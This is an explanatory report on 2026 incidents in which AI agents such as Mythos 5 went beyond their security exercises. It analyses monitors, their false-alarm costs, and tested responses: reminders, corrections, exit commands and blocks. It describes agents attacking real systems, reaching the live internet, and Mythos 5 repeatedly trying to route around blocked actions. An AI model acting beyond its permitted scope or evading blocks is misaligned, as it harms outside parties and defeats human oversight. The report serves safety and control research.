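Anthropic built a new monitor for sandbox probing and unexpected internet access in response to these incidents. The company says the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents, but gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. Testing the monitor on the incidents that prompted it shows little about how it would handle a different one.

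False alarms matter more for this monitor than for auto mode, because they end the whole task, whereas in auto mode the agent usually just tries something else. The Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, only about one in 2,000 harmless runs of that length would finish, if the errors were independent. To let 90% of such runs finish, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 18,000 harmless actions.

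Stopping runs could also lead testers to underestimate what a model can do, if the monitor ends the most persistent attempts at an exercise. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has published an estimate of this effect.

It is also unclear how people respond to the alarms, though one episode suggests that they dismiss some real ones. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flawed practice tasks, such as those that reward cheating, and people decide what to do about the flagged tasks. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says that problems were arriving faster than it could filter or fix them, but it doesn't report how many flags each reviewer handled or how many real ones reviewers dismissed.

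Hospitals have counted alarms per bed, and nurses have judged how many were false. No AI company has published the equivalent for its monitors, which would be how many alarms each reviewer receives in a day, how long each takes to check and what share are real. There are also no figures on whether people supervise agents less carefully once they have a monitor to rely on. OpenAI says monitoring all of Astra's tool use takes significant computing power but does not say how much.

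## What should happen after the alarm?

An alarm prevents harm only if something changes before the agent's next dangerous action. Researchers have tried four responses on the models from the 2026 incidents: reminding the agent of its limits, correcting its false premise, giving it a way to quit, and blocking its action. Nearly all the results come from replays, in which researchers edited a recorded transcript and let the model continue. The models, starting points and time limits differed, so the percentages don't reliably rank the four responses.

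### Reminding the agent of its limits

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 near points where it had acted harmfully and inserted a user message. The message limited the scope to the systems and accounts named in the task and instructed the model not to interact with any others. How well the message worked depended on how recently the model had read it.

| Model turns between the reminder and the replay | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
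|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. A few turns of the model's own activity could override a plain instruction.

The test may exaggerate how fast a live reminder would wear off. In the delayed versions, the turns after the reminder seem to come from the original recording, so the model saw itself carrying on as if it had ignored the reminder. In a live run, the model would usually have stopped before producing those turns. The lower figures are probably more relevant to a scope statement given at the start of a task, which may be hundreds of actions old by the time it matters.

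A monitor should remind the agent just before a risky action instead of relying on the original prompt. It could also repeat the reminder, but nobody knows whether an agent that ignored it once would obey it the next time.

A monitor can send a reminder without knowing what the agent has misunderstood. The same message suits an agent that thinks its target is simulated and one that, like Opus 4.7, knows the target is real but assumes it has permission.

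### Correcting the false premise

Hints that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. Anthropic then told it directly, adding one line to the output of the previous command identifying the machine at the other end of the connection as a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica. With that line added, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route for publishing the package, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

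Looking for a simulated target is reasonable in a security exercise, but Mythos 5 had already mistaken the real internet for a simulation and could make the same mistake about the next target. After correcting the agent about one machine, a monitor therefore has to keep checking the others.

The correction must also be right. If a monitor wrongly told an agent in a sealed exercise that its target was live, it would introduce a false premise. That error is safer than telling an agent with a live target that it is in an exercise, but it would spoil the exercise, and the agent might pay less attention to later corrections.

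AISI's experiment was less encouraging. The 16 corrections that Järviniemi and colleagues wrote into the compaction summary did not stop Mythos 5, and an explicit instruction not to attack failed in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, that instruction's true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

AISI's corrections may have failed partly because of where they were. They were scattered through a long summary that still listed the attack among its next steps, while Anthropic's line came last and concerned the machine the model was about to use. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that scope instructions would normally appear in the system prompt (the standing instructions for a model) or in a user's message. A sensible next test would be to delete the planned attack from the summary along with the false premise behind it.

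### Giving the agent a way to quit

When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending the task without penalty, provided it gave a valid reason, the model always quit within four turns of finding its target dead.

When the researchers replayed the run from a point about 100 actions later, where the agent was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it quit only 40% of the time, even though they gave it ten turns. By then it had begun to theorize that the flag might still be somewhere in a replica of the internet, which may have made the task seem possible again.

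The timing suggests offering the exit in the original instructions, or as soon as a monitor detects that the target is unreachable. The exit would probably help less if the agent still expects its plan to work, as Mythos 5 did for most of the PyPI run.

The exit also has to work. Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times with a misconfigured command. Software that alerted a person whenever an agent tried to quit would have drawn attention to the broken exercise without interpreting the agent's beliefs.

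Agents that are allowed to exit a task may give up on ones that are merely difficult. Anthropic had a similar worry about practice tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made models lazy, though the company no longer thinks they were particularly responsible. Requiring the agent to give a reason limits the problem because a program can check some reasons, such as a claim that the target machine isn't running. To measure the problem, researchers would need to offer the same exit in exercises the agent can solve and count how often it leaves early.

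### Blocking the action

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent learns that the action was blocked and why, and can then try something else. Anthropic ran a limited number of replays to see what the three models would do next:

- Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block with a similar action, which auto mode then blocked too.
- Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. It went on gathering information but did not attack anyone new.
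- The internal research model rarely resumed its attack, though auto mode would have blocked few of its actions in the first place.

Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5 in most cases, because the model made only simple changes to its blocked actions. Anthropic did not test how often the model would eventually get through.

Mythos 5 persisted against the defences of PyPI and GitHub, which gives some reason to doubt that individual blocks would stop it. Those defences could not alert the people running the exercise, whereas auto mode hands control to a person after three consecutive blocks. For an agent this persistent, that limit probably matters more than any individual block, provided the person doesn't approve the action out of habit.

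Blocking also gives the other responses time to work. At PocketOS, a reminder that arrived after the deletion command would have been useless. A monitor that held the command could have placed a correction directly in front of the agent, where Anthropic's results suggest it works best. Auto mode already does something similar by giving a reason for each block, but the replays don't show how much the reason helps.

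### Matching the response to the cost of a false alarm

If an alarm is false, a reminder wastes about one turn. A mistaken block wastes an action and the time the agent takes to find another way to do the job. Ending the task can waste much more, since a run can last more than a day.

A monitor should therefore require less evidence for a reminder than for ending a run. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the cost of the harm, *e* the share of harm that the response prevents, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the expected waste:

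*p × e × H > (1 − p) × C*

Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which the monitor should act:

*p > C ÷ (C + e × H)*

Suppose the harm would be as bad as losing 10,000 turns of work. A reminder that takes one turn and works 90% of the time is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is more than about one in 9,000. Ending the run, which loses 1,000 turns, is worthwhile if the chance is more than about one in 11, assuming that ending it always prevents the harm and the only alternative is to do nothing.

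The calculation changes if the monitor can either send a reminder or end the run. Ending the run is then better only if preventing the 10% of harm that the reminder would let through outweighs the extra disruption, which requires the alarm to be real about half the time. If the reminder worked only 40% of the time, ending the run would be better once the probability that the alarm was real passed about 14%.

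These figures are invented, and a company shouldn't simply trade damage to a stranger's system against its own lost work. A larger *H* would lower every threshold. But the calculation shows why each response should have its own threshold, and why when to use the severe response depends on how often the mild one works.

Pausing a run would often be less disruptive than ending it. Software can save the agent's state while a person checks the alarm, so a false alarm delays the run and takes some of the reviewer's time, though a login may expire or a network connection may drop. If reviewers can't keep up, the delays could become nearly as disruptive as lost runs.

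Responses that take little effort can also cause less obvious problems when a monitor uses them too often. In the laboratory experiment, frequent false alarms slowed students' responses to real ones. It is unclear whether AI agents would react the same way. The 90% figure doesn't help answer this, because it comes from replays in which the agent had not already received dozens of needless reminders.

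### Acting before diagnosing

A terrain warning in a cockpit tells the crew to pull up before they have worked out what went wrong. This is possible because climbing is nearly always safe, even if the warning is false. The horn on the Helios flight, by contrast, left the crew to diagnose the problem.

The equivalent instruction for an AI agent in a security exercise is to stop sending commands. Telling the agent to stop has an advantage over asking it to reconsider, because an agent with biased reasoning may explain away the question, as Mythos 5 often did when Anthropic challenged it.

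Stopping isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a live database could leave it unusable. For that kind of work, designers would have to decide in advance what the safe state is, and whether the agent should finish the current step or undo it.

Stopping an attack does not undo earlier damage, even in a security exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed UK AISI's incident 225 times with each of ten models. When the models did not continue the attack, they typically did not undo what had already been done to the maintainer. After the real incident, UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. Such cleanup can prevent further harm, since later agents in the exercise had found and reused accounts that an earlier agent created.

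### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Both organisations paused some of their testing after the incidents. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of the training.

Anthropic chose to end the task when its new live monitor raises an alarm, which is a severe response. It built a similar monitor for training but modified it to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. This matters because training can teach a model to avoid whatever reduces its reward, and avoiding detection may be easier than behaving well.

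The company also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt several practices, which it follows itself:

- Cyber tests run without internet access by default, and testers check the configuration before each evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model itself tries to escape from the test environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
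- Testers confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A live monitor that knows the scope reads the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic also recommends phrasing limits as instructions instead of claims. If someone misconfigures the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false and the agent starts with a false premise, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. This change is easy and sensible, although the reminder experiments suggest that an instruction at the start of a long run won't be enough on its own.

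The solvability check addresses the dead ends that preceded several of the incidents. But a target can also fail during a run, as two of Anthropic's did, so testers would need to keep checking the target throughout. A working exit command would also help.

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made the three changes it promised in August: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs its tests. It then resumed most of its evaluations. According to Anthropic, internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. The institute had said in August that staff would have to justify each decision to grant it. It also planned live monitoring that could block out-of-scope actions, and extra checks that the intended solution works.

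AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Restricting network access does this without detecting a false premise or persuading the agent of anything. This is harder to apply to ordinary work, where an agent such as the one at PocketOS may need access to live systems. There, a monitor has to distinguish legitimate commands from mistaken ones, and its false alarms disrupt people's work.
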